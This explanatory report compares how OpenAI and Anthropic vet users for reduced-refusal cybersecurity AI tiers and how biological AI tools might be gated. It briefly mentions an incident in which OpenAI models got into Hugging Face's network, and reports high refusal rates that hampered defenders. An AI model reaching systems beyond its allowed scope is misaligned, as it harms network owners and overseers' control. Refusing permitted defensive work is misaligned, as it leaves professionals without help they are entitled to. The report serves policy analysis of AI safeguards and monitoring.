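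The present tiers date from 10 August, when OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced Blue and Red alongside a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Many defenders had been running into high refusal rates from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed Astra, a general model, because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

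### What each tier opens

By late 2026 the tiers worked as follows.

| | Standard account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Anyone | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Approved businesses |
| Intended work | Reviewing and patching code, planning for threats | Sorting vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Penetration testing, red teaming, developing exploits, controlled vulnerability research |
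| General models with fewer refusals | None | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | These and newer ones, up to GPT-6.2 |
| Specialised security models | None | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Individuals with Blue still face the standard safeguards on OpenAI's best models, Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. They can use the newest model with its refusals or an older one that refuses less. OpenAI said it was working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue, but it has since done so only for Blue users whose organisation already has Red, and the exception does not cover GPT-6.2. The company's caution over Astra's hacking ability probably explains part of this. If the pattern continues, Blue will become less useful to independent defenders each time a stronger model appears.

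Both tiers still have many restrictions. In May, OpenAI said its safeguards would still stop approved defenders from activities including credential theft, malware deployment and exploiting other people's systems. Under the current rules, a Red customer may write an exploit but may use it on a system only with the owner's permission and within the limits the owner agreed to. Approved users cannot resell their access or build it into a product for customers. Even for Red users, the model can still refuse requests, and the system around it can block them.

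Approval does not change a model's default behavior. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, approved users have to turn Daybreak on, and the standard safeguards apply when it is off. This is a sensible precaution against accidents, because an agent doing routine programming does not need permission to write exploits.

Companies that do not qualify for access can hire one that does. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names partners such as Accenture, CrowdStrike and NCC Group, which may use Blue or Red while working for their customers. The partner keeps the access and agrees with the customer on the limits of each job. The 2025 proposal for differential access suggested a similar arrangement for important organisations that lack specialists. OpenAI relies on the partner to supply competent staff.

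### One request, four answers

OpenAI published the answers that four setups gave to the same request. The user asks for a tool that reads a browser's saved cookies on a Mac without prompting the owner for permission. Cookies can keep a person logged in to a website, so someone who copies them may not need the password. A security tester might want such a tool to show a client how much a thief could do from an employee's laptop, while a thief would want it to get into the employee's accounts.

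GPT-5.6 Sol refused both with its standard safeguards and through Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, although it belongs to Red. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

The request does not mention a client, a laptop or any permission, so a model could not have told from the text whether the user was a tester. Red approval substitutes for that information. But OpenAI approved the organisation before anyone typed the request, and the reviewers could not have known whose cookies the tool would later read, so the approval is evidence about the customer but only weak evidence about the job.

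### Blue's small step and Red's large one

OpenAI's refusal benchmark, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, shows the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% through Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 95.0% through Red.

For the most attack-like work, nearly all the protection depends on OpenAI's decision to grant Red. A company wrongly approved for Red gets help with almost all of it, while a person wrongly approved for Blue gets help with almost none. Strict checks therefore matter much more for Red, as would a test of skill if skill predicted safe use.

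The jump also leaves users without a stage in which to practise. An Advanced drone pilot in Canada can make short out-of-sight flights beside a building before qualifying for longer ones. Blue refuses 98% of requests for advanced security work, so a user's record on Blue is weak evidence of how she would behave with Red. Graduated driver licensing seems to work partly because beginners drive under restrictions for a while first, whereas Blue users get little practice at advanced work.

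OpenAI could probably train a model for a middle tier. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the same requests, and security researchers complained about its persistent refusals. A model like that would work as a middle tier if it refused the most dangerous two-fifths of requests, but it would mostly annoy professionals if its refusals were unpredictable. OpenAI's overall figure does not show which requests the model refused. The company is withdrawing the model from its API in February 2027.

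The test has other limits. OpenAI wrote it, it measures whether a model responded rather than whether the answer worked, and it leaves out the everyday defensive tasks that Blue is for.

Moving from Blue to Red reliably gives a customer a model that will do the work, but not always a more capable one. On ExploitBench, which asks an agent to turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did best under the standard limit of 300 turns. It also beat the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributes that result to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at building exploits for known vulnerabilities in an easier setting, and at judging how serious new ones were.

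### What an individual has to prove

A freelance security tester who wants Blue needs an eligible paid plan and a more secure login before she can verify her identity. She must register at least two ways of signing in, including a physical security key, a small device she connects to her computer. A passkey saved on her phone does not count as a physical key. OpenAI then switches off password sign-in and codes sent by text message, and gives her recovery keys to store. If she loses these keys and every way of signing in, she may never get the account back.

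A passport check cannot stop criminals from getting into Daybreak by stealing an approved user's account. Requiring a physical key makes this harder because a stolen password is no longer enough to log in. OpenAI announced the requirement for 1 September 2026 and gave existing users until 1 October.

She then verifies her identity. She must be at least 18 and live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. Passing every check does not guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

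That last factor is the closest the individual route comes to assessing competence. A well-known vulnerability researcher would presumably do well on it, but OpenAI does not list a certificate, an exam or a work sample among the steps, and does not say how it judges this ability. A student or a criminal with a clean identity could meet every stated requirement with a paid plan, a security key and a valid passport, though monitoring might catch the criminal later.

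| Check | Who faces it | What it establishes | Does it test skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid plan | Individuals | A paying account | No |
| Physical security key | Individuals | That the account is hard to steal | No |
| Identity, age and region | Individuals | A named adult in an eligible place | No |
| Organisation review | Organisations | The customer, its purpose and its trustworthiness | It may ask about the organisation's security capabilities |
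| Model approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Some Red customers | That OpenAI accepts the organisation for this model | No stated test |
| Approved network address for GPT-6 Cyber | Some Red customers | That requests come from the expected network | No |

### What an organisation has to prove

The freelance tester cannot apply for Red because OpenAI accepts applications only from businesses, although it says some individuals may have access as an exception. Any employee can start a company's application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. Buying a large contract does not guarantee access.

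Reviewers may ask about the applicant company's cybersecurity capabilities, the work it wants to do, the account it will use and anything else that helps them decide whether to trust it. The question about capabilities concerns the competence of the organisation as a whole, such as whether it has a security team with experience of authorised testing. OpenAI does not publish a minimum standard or say what evidence would satisfy a reviewer. Anthropic, by contrast, asks for evidence of skill for its higher tiers.

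OpenAI requires stronger verification for Red than for Blue, but it does not necessarily check each Red user more closely. It may verify a business through a single review of the organisation instead of checking each employee's identity. A workspace owner then chooses which employees can turn Daybreak on. When a company connects its own software, access belongs to a project, and staff use that project's key. An employee of a Red customer could therefore use GPT-5.6-Cyber without ever showing OpenAI a passport, while a freelancer has to show one for Blue.

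This is close to the FAA's proposed Part 108, under which drone operators would judge their own staff. The employer has the same conflict of interest, but the FAA would at least approve a large operator's training programme. OpenAI's published rules do not require Red customers to have a training programme.

OpenAI checks customers' authority to test a system less closely than their identity. Customers sign legal attestations and promise to test only systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI advises them to specify which systems the agent may touch, run it in an isolated environment, and have an automatic reviewer check risky actions before the agent carries them out. Like the parachute in the European drone rules, these steps mainly protect against accidents. They are less useful against a customer who lies about having permission, because the customer sets the limits.

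### Extra conditions for GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026. Only some Red customers have access so far, but the company plans to extend it to all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the gradual rollout to concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if attackers gained access to it.

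OpenAI's own results support the concern. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same research set-up. OpenAI rates the new model's security capabilities as Critical under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for grading dangerous abilities. It had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber one level lower, as High.

Customers need OpenAI's approval for this particular model, and their organisation must complete a security set-up. OpenAI tells customers who connect through the API to check that their network address is on an approved list, so a stolen project key should not work from a thief's own computer. Customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and answers OpenAI does not keep, must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing, presumably so that it can still look for misuse.

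OpenAI has also added supervision. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that the model checks in with the company more often when a user asks for something risky, and that OpenAI monitors the model more closely for rule-breaking. Part of the training imitated the incident in which OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's network. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the aim is a model that stays "within the scope that researchers set".

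None of the announced conditions tests the user's skill, and there is a case for that. When a model can write hundreds of exploits, a user's ability to write one herself matters less to what she can do with it. The skills that would help prevent accidents are setting an agent's limits correctly and noticing when it has crossed them. OpenAI could test these in a short practical exercise. It has instead tried to train the model to stay within its limits, which does not help if a careless user sets the wrong ones.

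The gain for expert users already looks large. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete tasks that earlier models had failed at over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI published his comment as a customer endorsement, so it is weak evidence of the typical effect. But if many specialists see similar gains, there is more reason to worry that a skill requirement would admit the people who could do the most harm.

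### Keeping access and losing it

OpenAI's published rules do not set an expiry date for Daybreak approval. Drone pilots have to renew after five years in Europe and refresh their knowledge every 24 months in Canada, because skill fades. Daybreak never tested skill, so there is no skill result to renew, and access depends instead on the account staying compliant. The freelance tester would lose access if she turned off the stronger login protection, removed her only qualifying key or dropped her paid plan.

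After correcting the problem, she has to apply again to regain access. If she lost access because of her login security, she also has to verify her identity again. OpenAI then reviews her application and may refuse it.

Some users lost Blue through no fault of their own when OpenAI found and corrected a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and emailed those users to ask them to reapply under the current requirements, but did not promise to restore their access. In its notice, OpenAI did not explain the error or say how many accounts it affected. The request to reapply suggests that the faulty process had approved people without verifying them properly. If so, the damage was probably limited, because Blue differs little from a standard account on the most attack-like requests. Losing the tool could still have been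 a serious problem for an honest defender in the middle of an investigation.

Users who think a decision is wrong have few ways to challenge it. They can retry verification if the system offers another attempt, but support staff cannot override the result, grant access, or give details of the checks behind it. This stops a criminal from talking a sympathetic employee into approving an account, but a qualified applicant may never learn whether the obstacle was her document, her location or something in her record. European aviation authorities have to give reasons when they reject a drone operator's application, and the operator can use those reasons to improve its next one.

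After approval, OpenAI relies on monitoring to find out what users intend. In late October it began telling Blue users that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models and strengthen its safeguards, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared that OpenAI would train competing products on their work. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at the company, told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. The security researchers most worth admitting often handle confidential flaws in clients' systems, so they have good reason to care whether OpenAI trains on their data or uses it only to prevent abuse.

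## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program: proof of skill for the higher tiers

Unlike OpenAI with Daybreak, Anthropic asks some applicants to its Cyber Verification Program to prove that they can do security work. The program has three tiers. A freelance tester can join the lowest by verifying her identity and describing her work. A company applying for the second must send evidence such as professional certificates, a testing accreditation or a credit for finding a published flaw. The third is for small teams that have permission to attack systems like power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government.

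### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

The programme grew out of two earlier ones. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. The flaws it had found included a 27-year-old one that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

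Anthropic seems to have chosen these partners for how many people depend on their software, a criterion the 2025 proposal for differential access called criticality. The announcement mentions no test of skill, and companies like Apple and Google obviously employ capable security staff. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, all of which had to meet its security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

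The second programme was for everyone else. Anthropic promised in a footnote to the Glasswing announcement that security professionals could apply for relief if new safeguards on its Opus models interfered with their work. This first Cyber Verification Program was free and had a single level. It covered Opus and Sonnet but not Mythos, so an independent researcher could get fewer refusals but not the strongest model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that access to models had joined talent, data and infrastructure as a source of competitive advantage in security, and that AI companies were helping to decide who had it.

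In August Anthropic tried a way of sharing Mythos 5, the next version, without letting users prompt it. Customers of its Claude Security product could have the model scan their code and suggest fixes, and partners began building it into their own tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is highest when a user can prompt a model directly and steer it towards harm. Users who can only receive patches cannot ask for an exploit, but the protection is incomplete, because a list of unfixed flaws would also help an attacker and anyone can submit copied open-source code as their own. Limiting the scans to customers on Enterprise plans probably reduces that risk.

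On 6 October Anthropic combined the two programmes into three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, and opened Mythos to all of them, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). (A US export order had interrupted access to Mythos 5 earlier in the year.)

### What each tier allows

The table summarises the current rules, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

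| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, building detection tools, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Also authorised penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development | Also authorised attacks on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
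| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks, access keys replaced every seven days | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand | None |

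Phishing-resistant login, such as a physical security key, does not work on a fake website. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require this kind of login too. It will also no longer allow long-lived access keys, which are long passwords that let programs use an account. Thieves often find these keys in code where programmers have left them.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bans any request with stated malicious intent. That last ban will catch very few criminals, since they have no reason to state their intent. The others matter more, because an honest tester with a badly configured agent could break one by accident. A model helping to test a power grid may show that an attacker could cause a blackout but must not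 cause one.

On a Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user, including those who don't work in security. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the 75 or 25 places. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attack tasks. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the results for Claude Opus 5.5.

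| | Tasks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| No approval | 50, all on the first prompt |
| Defense Access | 46 |
| Red Team Access | 0 |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the 50 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. As with Daybreak, nearly all the change comes at the second tier, but Anthropic got the full effect by removing its classifiers from an existing model instead of training a special one. It makes sense for Anthropic to start asking for evidence of skill at that tier.

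### The evidence for Red Team Access

What Anthropic asks for depends on the kind of applicant.

| Applicant | What it has to show |
|---|---|
| A company's own red team | Proof of a security programme; the team's lead and size; confirmation that each test has permission in advance; and one of certificates, public work or a redacted test report |
| An established testing firm | One of an official role in numbering vulnerabilities, full membership of FIRST, a recent credit for finding a vulnerability, or a testing accreditation |
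| A smaller testing firm without any of these | A business registration at least a year old; public information about its services; at least two testers with certificates; and a redacted contract, redacted report or client reference from the past 12 months |
| A government red team | The same as a company's own team, without the proof of a security programme |

FIRST is an international association of security incident response teams. The accreditations include CREST, an industry scheme, and CHECK, a British government one. Proof of a security programme can be an independent audit certificate, the cybersecurity part of an annual report, or a bug bounty scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws and has run for at least a year. Critical infrastructure operators must also show that they are on their sector's register.

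Only the smaller testing firms must have certified staff. An established firm can qualify on its accreditation or on a single recent credit, in its own name, for finding a vulnerability. The credit is the weakest item on the list. CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, gained more than 93,000 entries in 2026 by early November, and some of them concern minor flaws in obscure software. AI models have also made flaws much easier to find, so one credit shows less about a firm's skill than it did a few years ago. Anthropic can still turn down a firm with such a credit, since matching a row in the table does not guarantee approval.

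Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public register or a certificate issuer's page. It warns applicants that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and that the name on the evidence must match the applicant's. This makes it harder to use someone else's qualification.

Authority is harder to prove than skill. A company's own red team has to confirm that someone responsible for the systems authorises each test in advance. This is a promise about future work, and Anthropic does not ask to see each authorisation, so the programme has the gap that Jones and colleagues identified when they argued that agents cannot verify authority. A redacted report gives some indirect evidence, because a team that has planned a test, carried it out and written it up for a system's owner has worked with permission at least once.

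Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and describe work that Red Team Access blocks. Anthropic states no further skill requirement. Members of Project Glasswing get this top tier for current models without a new review because Anthropic picked them in April, although many joined to scan their own software rather than to test attacks on power grids.

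### What an OSCP certificate proves

The Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) is the best known of the certificates Anthropic names. The training company OffSec awards it after a practical exam. As of 2025, candidates had 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into computers on a private network while a supervisor watched by webcam, then another 24 hours to write a report on how they did it.

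Candidates need 70 of the exam's 100 points to pass. Three separate computers are worth 20 points each, half for getting in and half for taking full control. The other 40 points come from a group of linked Windows computers like those in an office network. A candidate who takes over the whole group still needs 30 points from the other three machines. OffSec can withhold points for steps that a candidate did not document well enough for someone else to repeat.

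In 2025 a package with the course, 90 days of practice and one attempt at the exam cost about $1,750. Certifying two testers would cost a small firm about $3,500 and take months of study.

The exam resembles Canada's flight review more than the American written test, because candidates have to do the work. It is also much longer, so it probably gives better evidence of how someone copes when a first attempt fails. Passing it is good evidence that a person can find a weakness, exploit it and explain the result to a client.

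Passing OffSec's exam gives little evidence of whether a person can keep an AI agent within its limits. Candidates may attack every target within the exam's rules, and nobody depends on the machines. OffSec also bans AI chatbots during the exam, so candidates never supervise an agent.

Anthropic does not say how recent a certificate must be. OffSec's original OSCP never expires, though since November 2024 OffSec has also issued the OSCP+, which expires after three years. A tester who passed the OSCP in 2016 and has since moved into management could still count as one of a small firm's two certificate holders.

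Anthropic also accepts the team as a whole, and an approved organisation can later add people from the team named in its application. New members must meet the security requirements, but Anthropic does not ask each of them for a certificate. A few certified testers could therefore open the tier to many colleagues, with the employer deciding who is skilled enough.

Certificates don't show what someone intends to do with their skills, which is probably why Anthropic also asks for background checks and, from smaller firms, business registration and recent client work. A thief would find it hard to get all of these quickly.

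### An illustration: 100,000 applicants

Some illustrative numbers help show how much an entry check can achieve, though Anthropic has not published any like them. Suppose that 100,000 people apply for access, 20 of them malicious, and that a good check refuses 95% of the malicious applicants and 2% of the honest ones. Criminals then steal one in every 10,000 approved honest accounts each year.

| | Malicious | Honest |
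|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20 | 99,980 |
| Refused | 19 | About 2,000 |
| Approved | 1 | About 97,980 |
| Approved accounts stolen in a year | | About 10 |

After a year, attackers control about 11 accounts. One belongs to a malicious applicant who passed the check, and the other ten were stolen from honest users, perhaps through lost passwords.

A perfect entry check would reduce the 11 to ten, while halving the rate of theft would reduce it to six. Theft also continues after the check, so with the same accounts and no new applicants, thieves would have taken about 30 accounts after three years, compared with the one that the check let through.

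Suppose Anthropic made the check stricter, so that it refused 99% of malicious applicants and 5% of honest ones. It would stop less than one more attacker and turn away about 3,000 more honest people, who would then have to use something else. Even with the original check, more than 99% of the people refused are honest, so a refusal is very weak evidence that an applicant is dangerous.

The conclusion depends on how many applicants are malicious and how much harm each account could do. If 200 of the applicants were malicious, ten would get through, and theft would matter only as much as the entry check. A malicious applicant may also do more damage than a thief, because she can use the account for months, while the owner of a stolen account may notice within days. Accounts differ in value too, so ten stolen Defense accounts might matter less than one wrongly approved red team. But malicious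 applicants would have to be fairly common, or much more harmful than thieves, before the entry check became the only thing worth improving.

This is a good argument for the security controls in Anthropic's tiers. An access key that expires after seven days will, on average, have three or four days left when it is stolen. Phishing-resistant login blocks the most common way to steal a password, and limits on outgoing traffic make it harder to get data out of a compromised computer. These controls prove nothing about the user, but they may prevent more misuse than the certificates do.

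Monitoring also matters because it tracks what an account does, so it can catch a thief, a malicious applicant or an employee who has turned dishonest. If it caught 80% of the 11 bad accounts early, that would be about nine.

A skill test matters less here. If half of the malicious applicants could not pass one, the expected number who get through would fall from one to one half. The ten stolen accounts would remain, except any whose honest owners had also failed the test. The test would help more if it excluded the people who gain most from the model, but a stolen account would give them the same help.

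### Working for clients

By default, approved organisations may use their access only on their own code, products and systems. Independent bug bounty research also counts as internal use. Anyone who wants to do security work for customers must apply again for each service or product.

For example, a testing firm that has traded for two years and has four testers, two of them certified, may get Defense Access within days of applying for Red Team Access. It receives the higher tier after two weeks or more, but it still cannot test a client's website, which is its whole business. For that it needs approval for a managed service, which takes about another week. Its client cannot apply instead, because Anthropic wants the firm that does the testing to be in the programme.

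A managed service works much like OpenAI's arrangement with its Daybreak partners. The firm's staff use Claude, review the results and hand over finished work, such as a report or corrected code. Customers never prompt the model or see its raw answers. The firm must explain how the service runs and name a company officer who signs off on it. Anthropic also accepts applications for products that customers can use without directing the model, but only for defensive work and with data retention turned on. It does not yet allow products that let customers prompt the model.

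A firm can be removed for serving customers without approval. The rule is necessary because those customers have not been verified. If an approved firm sold Red Team Access through a chat window, anyone with a credit card could effectively use the tier. The rule is difficult to enforce because a firm could paste a client's requests into its own account, and to Anthropic the traffic might look like ordinary internal work.

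### Data retention and removal

Anthropic generally requires participants in the programme to let it keep prompts and answers so that it can look for misuse. Its early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention. The current rules let organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models use the programme internally without any retention. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

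The exception is understandable, since a bank or software maker may not want a record of its unfixed flaws on another company's computers. But it weakens monitoring, the only safeguard in the illustration above that works against both account thieves and malicious applicants. Exempt organisations have presumably passed closer checks, but a company with thousands of employees is an attractive target for account theft.

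Anthropic limits access to the programme on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, because Bedrock does not yet let people review the warnings that automatic systems raise. For now, only organisations with a retention exemption can use the programme there.

Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants keep any lower tier they have earned and can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. This second chance is more useful than OpenAI's because Anthropic publishes what counts as evidence, but Anthropic's rules don't describe an independent appeal.

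The grounds for refusal are mostly about trust. An earlier October version of Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), listed the kind of work an organisation does, whether Anthropic can confirm its identity, and the tier it wants. It also listed the risk that a government could force the organisation to hand over its access, and whether the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A very skilled testing firm could fail on either of the last two, however many certificates it held.

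### What vetted access has produced

Anthropic's main evidence that vetted access works is the number of flaws its Glasswing partners have found. In October it reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July, and another 5,500 from scanning open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of them were rated critical or high. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of only some of the partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check this, because companies like Microsoft and Cisco fix their own software without reporting the flaws to Anthropic's public ledger.

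The open-source work is easier to check, and the picture there is worse. In November Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reviewed Anthropic's public records up to 2 November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives these totals:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings that Anthropic counts | 37,966 |
| Findings entered in the public ledger | 7,349 |
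| Of those, withdrawn | 419 |
| Of those, duplicates | 1,654 |
| Of those, marked fixed | 217 |

After removing the withdrawn and duplicate entries, 5,276 findings remain. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 217 of these were fixed, Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, and it had not yet reported the remaining 193. Between early September and early November, the ledger gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes. Garrity called the result a "staggering failure".

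Some of that criticism misleadingly compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the larger number includes every suspected flaw, even those nobody has checked. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. A fairer comparison is with the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers, about 4% of which had been fixed.

In Anthropic's ledger, a duplicate is a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings. The duplicates show that Anthropic was slow to notice repeats, but they are poor evidence for Garrity's other inference, that other people were finding the same flaws first.

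A later figure is somewhat better. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and had confirmation that 629 of them, about 12%, were patched. The ledger may have lagged behind repairs, which would explain part of the gap between 217 and 629. Either way, most of the reported flaws were still open.

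The reports vary in quality. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file transfer tool curl, received 45 from Anthropic. Of the 34 that the project had published, it rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to decide on nine. Flaws may be unusually hard to find in curl because so many people have already searched it. But Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk, which leaves the checking to people who are often volunteers.

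Checking suspected flaws is the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had found more than 29,000 suspected flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Discussing Glasswing the same month, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Access to a better model made flaws easier to find but did not supply the people to confirm and repair them. A tier system that admits more skilled users could help if they did some of that work. The $35 million in credits that Anthropic announced in August for open-source security is partly meant to pay for patching.

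VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it attributes to Anthropic. Garrity treats this as a sign that the flaws were never very dangerous, but it could equally mean that defenders repaired them in time, which was the project's purpose.

Most of the public record also concerns users other than those Anthropic vetted for the program. Anthropic ran the open-source scans and outside firms checked the results, so they reflect the model and Anthropic's own process more than the people it vetted. The survey of partners covers organisations that Anthropic chose before it asked anyone for a certificate. Anthropic has published no figures on how many Red Team applicants it has approved, which kinds of evidence they used, or how often approved users have broken the rules. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can compare certified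 testers with uncertified ones.

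## Biology: access for scientists and who gains most from AI

AI companies that give scientists access to biological capabilities mostly check where applicants work and what they plan to study. They publish no equivalent of the certificates that Anthropic accepts from security testers, perhaps because reviewers assume that research institutes employ trained people. A working software exploit can do damage as soon as someone runs it, but a biologist with a harmful design still has to make it work in a laboratory. This makes it harder to measure how much a model helps in biology, and whether it helps beginners or experts more.

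### Four levels of risk

Biological AI tools are models trained on data such as protein structures or genomes to predict or design something biological. Some could help a malicious user make a pathogen more dangerous. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose sorting these tools into four levels by how much they could contribute to misuse. As in European drone regulation, the tool's risk determines how much the user has to prove.

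The conditions also depend on what the user receives. Someone who downloads a model's code, data and weights (the numbers it learned in training) can remove its safeguards and share the model with others, which isn't possible through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on another organisation's computers.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
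|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes from across the living world, not validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that escape the immune system | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
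| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data to validate it | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with an interest in such tools. If access also requires a reason, the user would have to go through a call or an identity check. They would also have to show that they belong to the scientific community, for instance through their publications or their employer's line of work, and complete any existing training module on preventing misuse. For a specific project, the reviewer would also look at grant documents, ask how the institution oversees the work, or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

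These are mainly checks of identity and authority. A publication list is some evidence of competence, but the reviewer would use it to confirm that the applicant is a scientist, not to judge whether she can use the tool safely. Companies that make DNA to order are stricter, which makes sense because they ship physical material, while an AI tool supplies only information. When a customer's sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, these companies often also want a biosafety officer's signed approval.

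### One gene-therapy tool

The framework's level 3 example is a tool that designs versions of adeno-associated virus that the immune system does not recognise. Gene therapies often use this virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, but many people are already immune to it, which can stop the treatment from working. The tool could therefore help many patients, but one that did the same for a dangerous virus would be alarming.

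The developer would start with a list of misuse scenarios for eight types of tool, including the design of viral vectors like this one. Three features can then raise the risk level:

- training or validation on new experimental data;
- designs unlike anything in nature;
- an ability to generalise across many organisms.

This tool probably would not work for other viruses, which is a good reason to put it at level 3 instead of level 4.

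Suppose a biologist at a small gene-therapy company wants to use the model. To get API access, she gives her work email address, and the reviewer looks at the company's website because the name is unfamiliar. The developer can then watch how many requests she sends and flag any that concern a different virus. If she wants to download the model, she also shows identification or joins a video call, and the reviewer checks that the company really works on gene therapy. She signs a licence that forbids her to share the model. After that, the developer has little way of knowing what she does with it.

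The download is harder to get, and it is also harder to use because a scientist needs programming skill and enough computing power. The API removes that obstacle, so more scientists could use the tool, which Carter and Butchello count as a benefit. But it also removes an accidental competence test that might have stopped an unskilled person with bad intentions. Monitoring would have to make up for this, and they concede that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped.

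### Who would run the checks

The developer could register users of a level 2 tool, though even this is difficult for a university laboratory whose staff often change. Levels 3 and 4 need people to read applications, so Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms that host the tools, vet the users and monitor requests. A research funder could run a platform for scientists it already knows. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform for its own tools.

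Distrust could limit how many scientists take part. Foreign researchers might avoid a platform run by the US government. One interviewee told Carter and Butchello that some scientists would hesitate to identify themselves, fearing that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

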